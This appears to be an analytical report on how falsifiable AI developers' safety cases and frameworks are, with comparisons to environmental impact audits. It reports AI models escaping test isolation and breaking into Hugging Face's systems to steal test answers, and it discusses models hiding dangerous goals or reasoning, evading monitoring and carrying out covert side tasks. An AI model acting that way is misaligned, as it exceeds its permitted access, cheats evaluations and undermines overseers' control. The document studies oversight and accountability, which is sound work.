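The safety case lists as an open defeater, meaning an unresolved objection, that its risk limit of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation. The team allots half of that limit (1 in 20,000) to harm from human malice and a quarter (1 in 40,000) each to mistakes and scheming. These figures are budgets with no measurements behind them. The team leaves malice and mistakes to other safety cases, which it did not write, so three quarters of the permitted risk has no argument behind it yet.

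The team has made a vague top claim precise, but nobody could test it directly in practice, either. Testing it at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 three-month periods without such harm, or 7,500 years of operation. The harm also counts whenever it appears during a robot's lifetime, which may be long after the three months have ended.

The lower-level claims are more useful. One is that the company's checks will catch harmful code before it enters the product. To test this, staff would plant harmful changes, including attacks split across two to five submissions, and count how many the checks catch. The checks could clearly fail this test. But the team hasn't yet set a number for the required catch rate, which it writes as $E$, or gathered any of the evidence.

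Trying to be specific changed what the imaginary company was deciding. Instead of whether to deploy the agent, it now decides only whether to pay for more work on the controls. The part inherited from DeepMind still doesn't define "basic situational awareness", and the paper warns that this leaves room to build or interpret tests "towards a desired conclusion".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, had much better access to a developer when it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which resemble safety cases. It read unredacted drafts and asked the company questions. The reports cover sabotage, meaning actions by an AI system that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

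*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low but wanted several claims to be more definite. Anthropic had said that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR suggested stating how long a task would have to be before the claim applied. It also wanted Anthropic to identify which results would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently.

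Before publication, Anthropic revised its report in response to some of METR's objections and answered some of the others directly. An earlier version of METR's review contained 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version contains 3 significant and 9 minor.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, criticizes the "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about the long tasks the model could complete. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. This objection is partly empirical, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), about another Anthropic report, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

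Anthropic also never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR rated this a minor issue, but it is more important than that because testers had already seen the model misbehave in less serious ways. Without a stated limit, Anthropic can treat each new incident as compatible with the claim.

Two other claims in the same report show how a lack of evidence of danger can look like evidence of safety. Anthropic said that its assessment had found no sign of dangerous goals, and METR agreed. Anthropic also said that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and METR marked itself "uncertain". If a safe model always passes the assessment, a pass raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 10 if a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, but by a factor of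 only 1.1 if a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time. The clean result is therefore very weak evidence of safety until someone establishes whether the model could hide dangerous goals.

Developers can tell a model to misbehave and see how far it gets. This partly tests the phrase "even if misaligned" in DeepMind's claim, although Barrett and colleagues call that phrase untestable. Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to carry out suspicious side tasks during ordinary work without attracting attention, and found it significantly better at this than earlier models. METR expects further training could raise the scores, so the test doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability, but it can refute a claim that the model is incapable of such behaviour.

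METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic displays of new ability. A few weeks without incident provide almost no evidence about rare catastrophes, but they provide more about the model's abilities, because some of its many users would probably have discovered a large new one and shown it off.

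An expert reviewer can therefore endorse a safety argument while complaining that parts of it are hard to falsify. METR's agreement doesn't show that the wording misled its reviewers, because they also had private information and their own measurements of the model.

### Six ways to avoid refutation

The readings of DeepMind's and Anthropic's documents found six kinds of argument that are hard to refute. The last column gives one possible fix for each.

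| Form | Published example | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined harm | DeepMind's model could not cause "severe harm" | It will not cause an incident costing more than $1 billion |
| Open scope | DeepMind's claim covers "internal deployment" | It covers named teams, tools and permissions |
| No condition for expiry | DeepMind's case extends to successors within four months, whatever they can do | The case lapses if a successor passes any two of the stealth tests |
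| Unexplained expert judgement | Anthropic limits the model's abilities mainly by a small staff survey | Staff name tasks in advance that the model will fail |
| Absence of evidence | Anthropic's assessment found no dangerous goals | The same assessment must also detect 9 in 10 models trained to have such goals |
| Doubts the author accepts | DeepMind lists defeaters and expects its case to hold | Each doubt has an estimated risk and a maximum |

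Not every safety argument has all six faults. Anthropic, for example, listed the claims that must remain true for its sabotage assessment to apply to later models, and METR proposed adding another. METR's updated review covers a report that applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so Anthropic can't use that report to defend the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases in general for presenting a system as safe because the developer can't find problems with it at deployment. By contrast, they say, aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not merely because planes don't crash in tests. They also criticise a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. Much of what they examine is proposals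 and sketches, which show how researchers think a safety case should look more than what companies have used to win approval.

A bad safety case did win approval in an older industry. An RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and the manufacturer had left many of the listed hazards open or unclassified. Those two failings match the last two rows of the table.

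In the year of the accident, William Greenwell and colleagues published a list of common fallacies in safety arguments, drawn partly from real cases. It includes vagueness and arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. They intended it for engineers who review safety arguments without training in logic.

### Do reviewers agree about flaws?

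A list of fallacies helps only if reviewers can recognise them. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case pooled their notes from a first reading, and together they had spotted many of the problems they later developed in detail. Those with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more, though six people are too few to measure the effect. The pooled results suggest that a single reviewer would have missed a lot.

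Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analyse an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 wrote defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. The paper gives the number of defeaters as 171 in one place and 172 in another. Two human reviewers independently scored each defeater's description of what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. They gave each of these three parts 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

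Statisticians measure this kind of agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 out of 75, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced 57%, so kappa was −0.02. The best result, for where the flaws were in the same case, was 0.44.

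The disagreement is less serious than these figures suggest. In the "why" scores for cruise control, each reviewer gave only one defeater a 0, so they mostly disagreed about whether an explanation was generic or specific, not whether the doubt was nonsense. Still, if experts can't agree on which doubts are specific, a developer could easily dismiss an awkward one as too general to answer.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the scoring. They report that it agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But they measured this largely on defeaters they had selected because the two reviewers disagreed about them, so almost any third judge would look good by comparison. On the "why" scores for those defeaters, the software's agreement with either reviewer was still close to chance.

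This experiment tested how people rate flaws that someone has already pointed out. To learn whether reviewers notice flaws themselves, an experimenter would have to plant some in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find. The August 2026 team designed a similar test, in which a decision-maker has to deal with a plausible but logically flawed AI output. The team has not yet given the test to anyone.

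Machine-written defeaters could make reviews faster, since a reviewer can get a hundred doubts in minutes. But a developer could also use them to mislead reviewers, by answering 150 generic doubts at length, leaving out the five that matter and citing the total as proof of diligence.

Better records would make that harder. Gohar and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and drew up 16 requirements for documenting defeaters, which are doubts about a safety case. Developers would have to record who raised each doubt, which part of the system it affects, why they dismissed it and what would make them reconsider. An auditor could then look up the five doubts that got short answers. The team has tried its template on two systems and leaves user testing for future work.

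### Why the wording is vague

A close reader can see that a claim has no threshold but can't tell why. DeepMind said it left open what counts as severe harm because society should decide that, and this reason may be sincere. Haste, honest uncertainty or a wish to avoid being proved wrong could produce the same gap. Even after the Nimrod crash, when investigators could question witnesses and read internal documents, Haddon-Cave blamed a combination of incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

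Before judging DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues tried to work out why the company had published it. They came up with 14 possible purposes, and the published text is consistent with all of them. The purposes include supporting a deployment decision, sharing a research method, inviting outside criticism, pre-empting criticism and heading off regulation.

Reviewers also see only what developers release. DeepMind's case drew 20 specific objections because it gave reviewers enough detail to criticize, while a company that publishes one reassuring paragraph may draw none. Counting the flaws in published cases would therefore make the most open developers look the worst.

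A flaw in the argument also doesn't mean that the system is dangerous. The three counter-cases against DeepMind show at most that its conclusion is unproven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been as harmless as the company said. To show that a developer had gamed its safety case, an investigator would need evidence from outside the text, such as an earlier draft with a number the developer later removed.

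## Disputes and events that tested developers' safety statements

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply safety rules it had written a year earlier, before it knew which models they would cover. Critics could compare the rules with what the company did, and its models' behavior also tested some of its statements.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, this was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's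 thresholds on all three hacking tests and had solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

For a model at this level, OpenAI had promised "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards apply when OpenAI's own staff use the model, and are meant to stop a model with the wrong aims from, for example, sabotaging research or evading the company's monitoring. The entry in the framework's table of requirements sets no further condition.

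The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53, California's new AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

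OpenAI had already defended itself in the system card. It wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant that a model needs these safeguards only if it has High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

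### Testing the two readings

Let $H$ stand for High hacking ability, $L$ for long-range autonomy and $M$ for the duty to have safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project and OpenAI read the rule as

$$H \Rightarrow M \qquad\text{and}\qquad (H \wedge L) \Rightarrow M$$

respectively.

The Midas Project's reading fits both the entry as written and the appendix that the entry cites, where OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy as one way to meet the requirement. OpenAI would have little reason to list that if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy.

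OpenAI bases its reading on the neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the risk. There, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get round its monitoring could be dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The phrase was in the framework from the start, but only in the description of the risk, not in the requirement. It is reasonable to think the requirement applies only where the risk exists, though a careful drafter would have put the condition in both columns.

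Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. But an outside critic had noticed the ambiguity before anyone had a stake in it. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger the safeguards, and added in a footnote that they might also depend on long-range autonomy. Stein-Perlman called OpenAI "very untrustworthy" in the same post, so he was unlikely to be making excuses for it. His footnote is good evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity in February, but it also means the company had ten months to fix it.

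The readings differ less than they appear to in the dispute. Even under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy.

| What tests show about autonomy | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks it | OpenAI can meet the requirement by documenting this | OpenAI owes nothing |
| Nobody can tell | OpenAI must have other safeguards | OpenAI owes nothing, as it applied the rule |
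| The model has it | OpenAI must have other safeguards | OpenAI must have safeguards |

The dispute is about the middle row, and GPT-5.3-Codex arguably belonged there. OpenAI admitted that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It relied on its own experts' judgement and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI's testers thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company.

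OpenAI assumed the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but assumed the model lacked it. The two abilities overlap, since one way to count as High is to automate an attack from beginning to end, and OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy is carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. A company that can't rule out High hacking ability will therefore find it hard to rule out long-range autonomy.

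A measurable definition of long-range autonomy would have settled the dispute in advance. For example, OpenAI could have written that a model has long-range autonomy if it completes, without help, at least 2 of 10 agreed exercises that take a skilled team a week, and that an untested model counts as having it. If GPT-5.3-Codex had then completed none, it would have satisfied both the Midas Project's reading and OpenAI's. If it had completed five, both readings would have required more safeguards. Adding the words "and long-range autonomy" to the entry would have shown which reading was right, but people could still have argued about whether the model had that autonomy.

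The choice of interpretation mattered in practice. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

### What happened to the wording

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised in the system card to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

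In May 2026, OpenAI instead published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under the California law. In the section on mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and doesn't link any level of hacking ability to safeguards against misalignment, so a critic would find it much harder to bring the same complaint under the new document. OpenAI does make its claims easier to test by committing to record, when it accepts a risk, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding.

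The older framework remains in use, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new one. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic made a similar move shortly before the law took effect. It wrote a thinner document for legal compliance and kept its detailed policy voluntary. Gallagher was presenting the Midas Project's own findings, so this is one party's account.

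### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The intrusion let critics check several of OpenAI's statements against a real event.

The intrusion didn't refute the February claim about autonomy, because GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't involved, but it made the same defence much harder to use for the newer models. In a July Fortune article about the intrusion, Nolan (2026) reported that these models had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards against misalignment were now.

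Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can build working attacks "of all severity levels" on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Johnston thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute because the flaws they had used might not cover every level of severity. OpenAI also hadn't specified how many systems count as "many".

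OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August, it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, without explaining how the intrusion had affected that assessment. OpenAI may have been right, because one intrusion doesn't establish that a model can break into many systems. But a threshold does little to constrain a developer if experts still can't agree whether a model that broke into another company has crossed it.

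The intrusion was clearer evidence about isolation, because it refuted the assumption that the isolation controls would hold. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them". The company had lowered the models' other safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, so the test's safety depended heavily on those controls.

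It is harder to find a published promise that the intrusion broke. The Preparedness Framework lists restricted internet access as one possible safeguard, and suggests that a developer could claim a model "can't take actions that cause harm" because of such restrictions. But OpenAI gave that claim as an example and didn't make it about these tests. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes isolated environments with network access off by default, but for the product that customers use. If OpenAI had published a claim such as "no model under test will reach an outside system this year", the intrusion would have refuted it.

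### A rule with a time limit

After the intrusion, OpenAI made some statements that were easier to check. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Under a new system, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and should pause the activity if they can't.

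Suppose a model under test reached the internet without permission. An alert went out 10 minutes after monitors detected this, but staff debated for four hours before pausing the job. The alert would have been quick enough, but the pause would have come three and a half hours too late if OpenAI classed the event as a likely breach of a critical boundary. Unauthorized internet access sounds like such a breach, but the August post doesn't list which boundaries are critical.

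The time limits are goals and instructions to staff, so missing one doesn't prove a statement false the way a counterexample disproves a general claim. But because the limits are numerical, an outsider with a timeline of an incident could see which part of the system worked and which failed, something they couldn't do with a promise to respond "promptly".

### An order to halt

OpenAI's next model, Astra, tested a more demanding commitment. Under the framework, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard.

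On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced stricter security controls and paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Other work continued, and OpenAI said the controls would allow development to continue safely.

It is unclear whether this counted as a halt. OpenAI could say that "cannot rule out" is different from "reaches", although in February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of the same doubt. It could also say that it had met the condition for continuing by specifying stricter controls. The framework requires only that OpenAI specify the standards, not that an outsider confirm they are good enough, so a developer could end a halt on the day it began by publishing a list of standards.

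Besides publishing a list, OpenAI had by 18 August paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. These steps are expensive, and a company that only wanted to look compliant would probably have done less, but they still fall short of the plain meaning of "halt further development".

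OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model was Critical. This also appears to have disproved the company's April 2025 forecast that it would update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, OpenAI still described the update as future work.

### Moving the line

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a threshold that was much harder to misread. Gallagher reports that its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company's reason was that the model was meant for coding, so the limit didn't apply to it.

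The argument has some merit, since a test built around conversation may reveal little about a coding tool. But Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act by itself, as coding agents do. And if xAI thought coding models should be exempt, it could have said so in the framework a week earlier. The precise number didn't stop the release, but it let outsiders see that xAI had later narrowed the rule.

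A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, barely passed with a score of 49%. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the score by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so 49% would hardly distinguish the model from one that lies 51% of the time. A developer that can adjust a model and retest it can also stop as soon as the score drops below the limit. Nothing in Gallagher's account shows that xAI did this.

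Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if a model became too capable for the safeguards it could provide. According to Gallagher, Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason more relevant to gaming, which was that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, his account shows how a firm rule can tempt developers to game the measurements instead of the wording. If crossing a threshold means stopping work, everyone involved has a reason to hope for low test results. Gallagher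 doesn't identify a model that was about to trigger a pause, so this case is better evidence of commercial pressure than of a company relaxing its rules to let one model through.

Google's dispute was about whether its framework required new evaluations. The framework calls for them when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations covered the updated mode, and later added that it had run further safety evaluations before the launch. The framework sets no number for "material", but it is hard to think of a definition that would exclude this increase.

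### How common is this?

The cases show that a developer can release a model under its own interpretation of an unclear rule without needing an independent body's agreement, and one well-documented example is enough to establish this. They also show that a developer can make an exception even when a threshold is numerical.

These cases can't show how often such disputes occur. The Midas Project looks for broken commitments, so its examples will include few decisions that went as promised. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Suppose the four companies discussed here are among them, and each has had one disputed decision. If all 12 companies made 5 decisions each under their frameworks in a year, about 7% of the decisions would have led to a dispute. If each made 50, the share would be below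 1%.

The true rate of gaming could be lower than the rate of disputes, because some of these developers may have had good reasons. It could also be higher, because when a company decides privately that a model falls just below a threshold, outsiders may never learn that the decision was close. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of every such decision, disputed or not, at a sample of companies.

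## What audits of environmental predictions found

Nobody has a complete list of the decisions AI companies have made under their safety frameworks. Environmental regulators have a more complete record, because many countries require project developers to publish predictions of environmental effects before they can build. Researchers have gone back to samples of these documents years later and compared the predictions with what happened.

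In an environmental impact assessment, the developer of a large project such as a mine or a power station, or a government agency, writes an environmental impact statement before work starts. The statement predicts the project's effects and proposes ways to reduce the harmful ones. A public authority reads it and decides whether to allow the project. Someone may later audit the predictions by comparing them with the outcome, though often nobody does. A prediction is auditable if it is precise enough, and has enough data behind it, for that comparison. The United States introduced these assessments with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, and governments around the world have adopted versions of them.

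An environmental impact statement resembles a safety case. Its author usually wants approval and chooses the wording, and the authority has to decide before anyone can know whether the claims are true. But many environmental effects, such as traffic, noise and jobs, appear within a few years of approval, so predictions about them should be much easier to check than claims about a rare catastrophe.

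### 865 British predictions

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects that had received planning permission. They visited the sites, interviewed people and read the records. They could audit 488 predictions (56%), of which they judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They couldn't audit the other 377 (44%), mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and "time dependency" (roughly, the answer depends on when someone looks). They found only six unpredicted impacts.

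Among the predictions they could check, a little over 78% were accurate or nearly so. The accuracy of all 865 depends on the ones nobody could check. If a share $q$ of those 377 came true, the overall accuracy is

$$\frac{383+377q}{865}.$$

| Share of the unauditable predictions that came true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Half | 66% |
| The same share as among the auditable ones | 78% |
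| All | 88% |

The true figure therefore lies between 44% and 88%. It would be near 78% if data went missing at random, which is doubtful. A developer that expects bad results may not collect them, which would make the true figure lower. But nobody monitors obviously trivial effects either, and predictions that they would be trivial were probably right, which would make it higher.

The bounds make most sense for predictions that lacked data. $q$ has no clear value for a vague prediction such as "some disturbance to birds", because even perfect records of every bird might not settle whether it came true.

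All 28 projects had won permission, so vague predictions didn't prevent their approval. Wood and colleagues didn't compare these projects with ones that the authorities refused, so their audit can't show whether vagueness helped. Missing data and timing also explain some of the 44% of predictions that couldn't be audited, so the share affected by vagueness was smaller. Most predictions were specific enough for an auditor to check.

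### Counting vague predictions as correct

An American audit published in 1987 covered 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements. It classed few of them as inaccurate, but only 30% were, without qualification, close to what happened, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague.

This way of scoring rewards vagueness. Suppose 200 of the 377 unauditable British predictions were vague, and Wood and colleagues had counted them as accurate. The accuracy rate among scored predictions would have risen from 78% to 85% without anyone learning more about the projects. A developer judged by such a rate could improve it by replacing its riskiest forecasts with phrases that fit any outcome. An auditor can prevent this by reporting the unauditable predictions separately, as Wood and colleagues did, and publishing their number alongside the accuracy rate.

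In Australia, Ralf Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. This figure may not be comparable with the British result, which looks much better, because "less than 50% accurate" could mean either that most predictions were wrong or that the typical effect differed from its forecast by a factor of two. In the second case, an auditor with a generous definition of "nearly accurate" might still pass many of the forecasts.

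### Judgement without reasons

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined how conclusions were reached in 68 impact statements from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. Most of the statements were begun between 2012 and 2015. The study didn't check what happened after the statements were written.

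The most important conclusion in many of these documents is whether an impact is "significant", because the authority weighs significant impacts against the project's benefits. The median statement reported two significant impacts from the project itself and none from the project combined with others. About 69% didn't clearly describe how they defined significance. Roughly half used a numerical threshold for some impacts, often without explaining why they chose that number, but all 68 relied on professional judgement for most or all of their conclusions.

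Singh and colleagues also looked for phrases such as "where feasible", "to the extent possible" and "explore the possibility of", which leave it unclear whether the developer will do anything about an impact. They found such wording in only about 5% to 11% of the proposed measures. Unexplained judgement was a more common problem, and a rule banning these phrases would leave most of it in place.

In 19% of the statements, the assessors rated impacts both before and after the measures meant to reduce them. They started with 447 significant impacts for which they proposed measures and ended with 22, in effect assuming that the measures would succeed about 95% of the time. If the measures worked only 80% of the time, 89 significant impacts would remain, four times as many. Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how well its measures would work and how uncertain that was. A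 conclusion that an impact on a river or forest is "not significant" can therefore depend almost entirely on an untested assumption about the developer's own remedy. Safety cases that rely on safeguards can have the same weakness.

Nine of the statements were for mines at risk of acid drainage, in which water that has passed through exposed rock turns acidic and pollutes streams. This can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Most of these statements made predictions for no more than four years after closure, and only one used a period that matched the published science. A prediction of clean water for four years is precise and easy to check, but it can come true at a mine that pollutes the river in year 20. All nine mines planned to prevent or treat the drainage, and Singh and colleagues accept that the plans might work, but a short forecast can't show whether they will.

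Few significant impacts could also mean that the system works. Developers may abandon or redesign the worst projects before anyone writes a statement, so that only fairly harmless ones reach this stage. Singh and colleagues raise this explanation, and their data can't exclude it. When they collected the data, authorities had approved 78% of the projects, rejected 4% and not yet decided on the rest, which is consistent with either explanation.

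### Promises that nobody checks

Nepal's authorities have approved more than 450 environmental assessments since 1997. *The pending promises of mitigation measures in Environmental Impact Assessments* (Paudel, Ghimire and Phelps, 2025) identified 26 measures that hydropower developers commonly promise, then examined nine projects through site visits and interviews with staff and local residents. Developers had carried out few of the measures, and some had blatantly violated good practice. The government had monitored only about 15% of approved projects.

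Paudel and colleagues chose their nine projects deliberately, so the sample can't give a reliable rate for the whole country. But the low rate of monitoring is enough to explain why a developer might break a promise. Suppose a developer can save $1 million by breaking one, has a 15% chance of being inspected, and would be caught by any inspection. Keeping the promise is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds about $6.7 million. A developer in this position gains little from evasive wording, because it can make a specific promise and break it.

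A survey reported in *Beyond the Banks* also lists poor follow-up and weak enforcement among the main problems with Nepal's rivers. About 80% of the officials, developers, researchers and others surveyed believed that no hydropower project in the country had provided adequate environmental flows, the water that a dam must leave in the river to keep it alive. But only half of the respondents were familiar with the concept, so the 80% must include people who knew little about it, which makes the survey weaker evidence than the field visits.

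Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in south-west England, has been studied much more closely. A team at Oxford Brookes University compared monitoring data with the developer's predictions and targets (Glasson, 2024, *Assessing the Effectiveness of NSIP EIA Predictions in Practice*).

| Subject | Prediction or target | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who reach the site by bus | 87% | Above 90% in every quarter from early 2017 |
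| Workers who drive to the two park-and-ride sites | 58% and 60% | 80% and 75% |
| Recruits who had been unemployed | 8% | 1% |
| Lorry deliveries on a weekday | At most 750 | Consistently within the limit |
| Noise, air and water quality | Various | Little public information on monitoring, but few complaints |
| Ecology | Various | No public information that the team could find |

The developer did well on several things it could control directly, such as buses to the site and lorry deliveries. It missed other targets, and outsiders could see this. The gaps in public information are mostly about the natural environment, which most readers would expect an environmental assessment to cover. The developer may have collected those data and kept them private, but without the data, outsiders would find a precise prediction as hard to check as a vague one.

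The forecast of the peak workforce at Hinkley also changed, rising from 5,600 to 8,500 and then to 10,500. If the actual peak is 8,500, the first forecast was about a third too low, the second was exact and the third was too high. Comparing the outcome with the latest forecast will therefore tell an auditor little about the forecast the authority based its decision on. Glasson adds that the parties hadn't agreed on basic definitions, including who counts as a worker.

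### Precise and wrong

Predictions about the benefits of a project are often very specific. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) checked forecasts for three coal mines built in the habitat of endangered caribou in British Columbia. The mines produced only 59% of the forecast employment and 34% of the forecast corporate tax revenue. The authorities had approved them partly because they judged that these benefits outweighed the harm.

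The developers had made falsifiable claims about jobs and taxes, and the claims were false. The developers still won approval, because the audit came long after the decision and nobody routinely checks economic forecasts of this kind. Falsifiability helped Collard and colleagues discover the error, but too late to help the officials who had to weigh the jobs against the caribou.

Estimates of greenhouse gas emissions are often wrong too, but they are not always too low. APO, an Australian online library of policy research, summarises a study in which two in three fossil fuel projects had emissions that differed from their estimates by more than 25%. Only one in five emitted more than estimated, according to the headline of The Conversation's *1 in 5 fossil fuel projects overshoot their original estimations for emissions*. If both figures describe the same projects, nearly half of them emitted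 more than 25% less than their developers had estimated. One gas project, however, may have exceeded its estimate by 1,800% to 2,000%.

Developers may overestimate impacts deliberately, because a high estimate protects them if the public treats it as a ceiling. Impacts could also fall below estimates because output was lower than planned or because developers were ordinarily cautious. An auditor can't tell from the totals which explanation is right, but can at least report how far each project's impact fell below its estimate, as well as how many projects exceeded theirs.

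Developers can also make a numerical prediction vague by giving a very wide range. Glasson found this in economic forecasts for the Aberdeen offshore wind farm, and describes the "use and misuse" of scenarios whose predictions were very far apart. The forecasts still overestimated jobs during construction and underestimated them during operation. At the peak of construction, about 500 people worked on the installation vessels, and only about 10% of them were British.

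Suppose one developer says that it is 90% sure its project will create between 400 and 600 jobs, while another gives a range of 50 to 5,000. The second forecast is almost impossible to refute. Statisticians deal with this by scoring the width of a range as well as whether the outcome falls inside it. For a 90% range from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $x$, a standard penalty is

$$(u-l)+20\max(l-x,0)+20\max(x-u,0).$$

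If the project creates 700 jobs, the first developer has a penalty of 200 + 20 × 100 = 2,200, and the second has a penalty of 4,950. The narrow forecast gets the better score, even though only the wide one was right, because it was much more informative. A forecaster does best under this rule by giving the range he really believes, with a 5% chance of an outcome beyond each end.

### The worst-case rule

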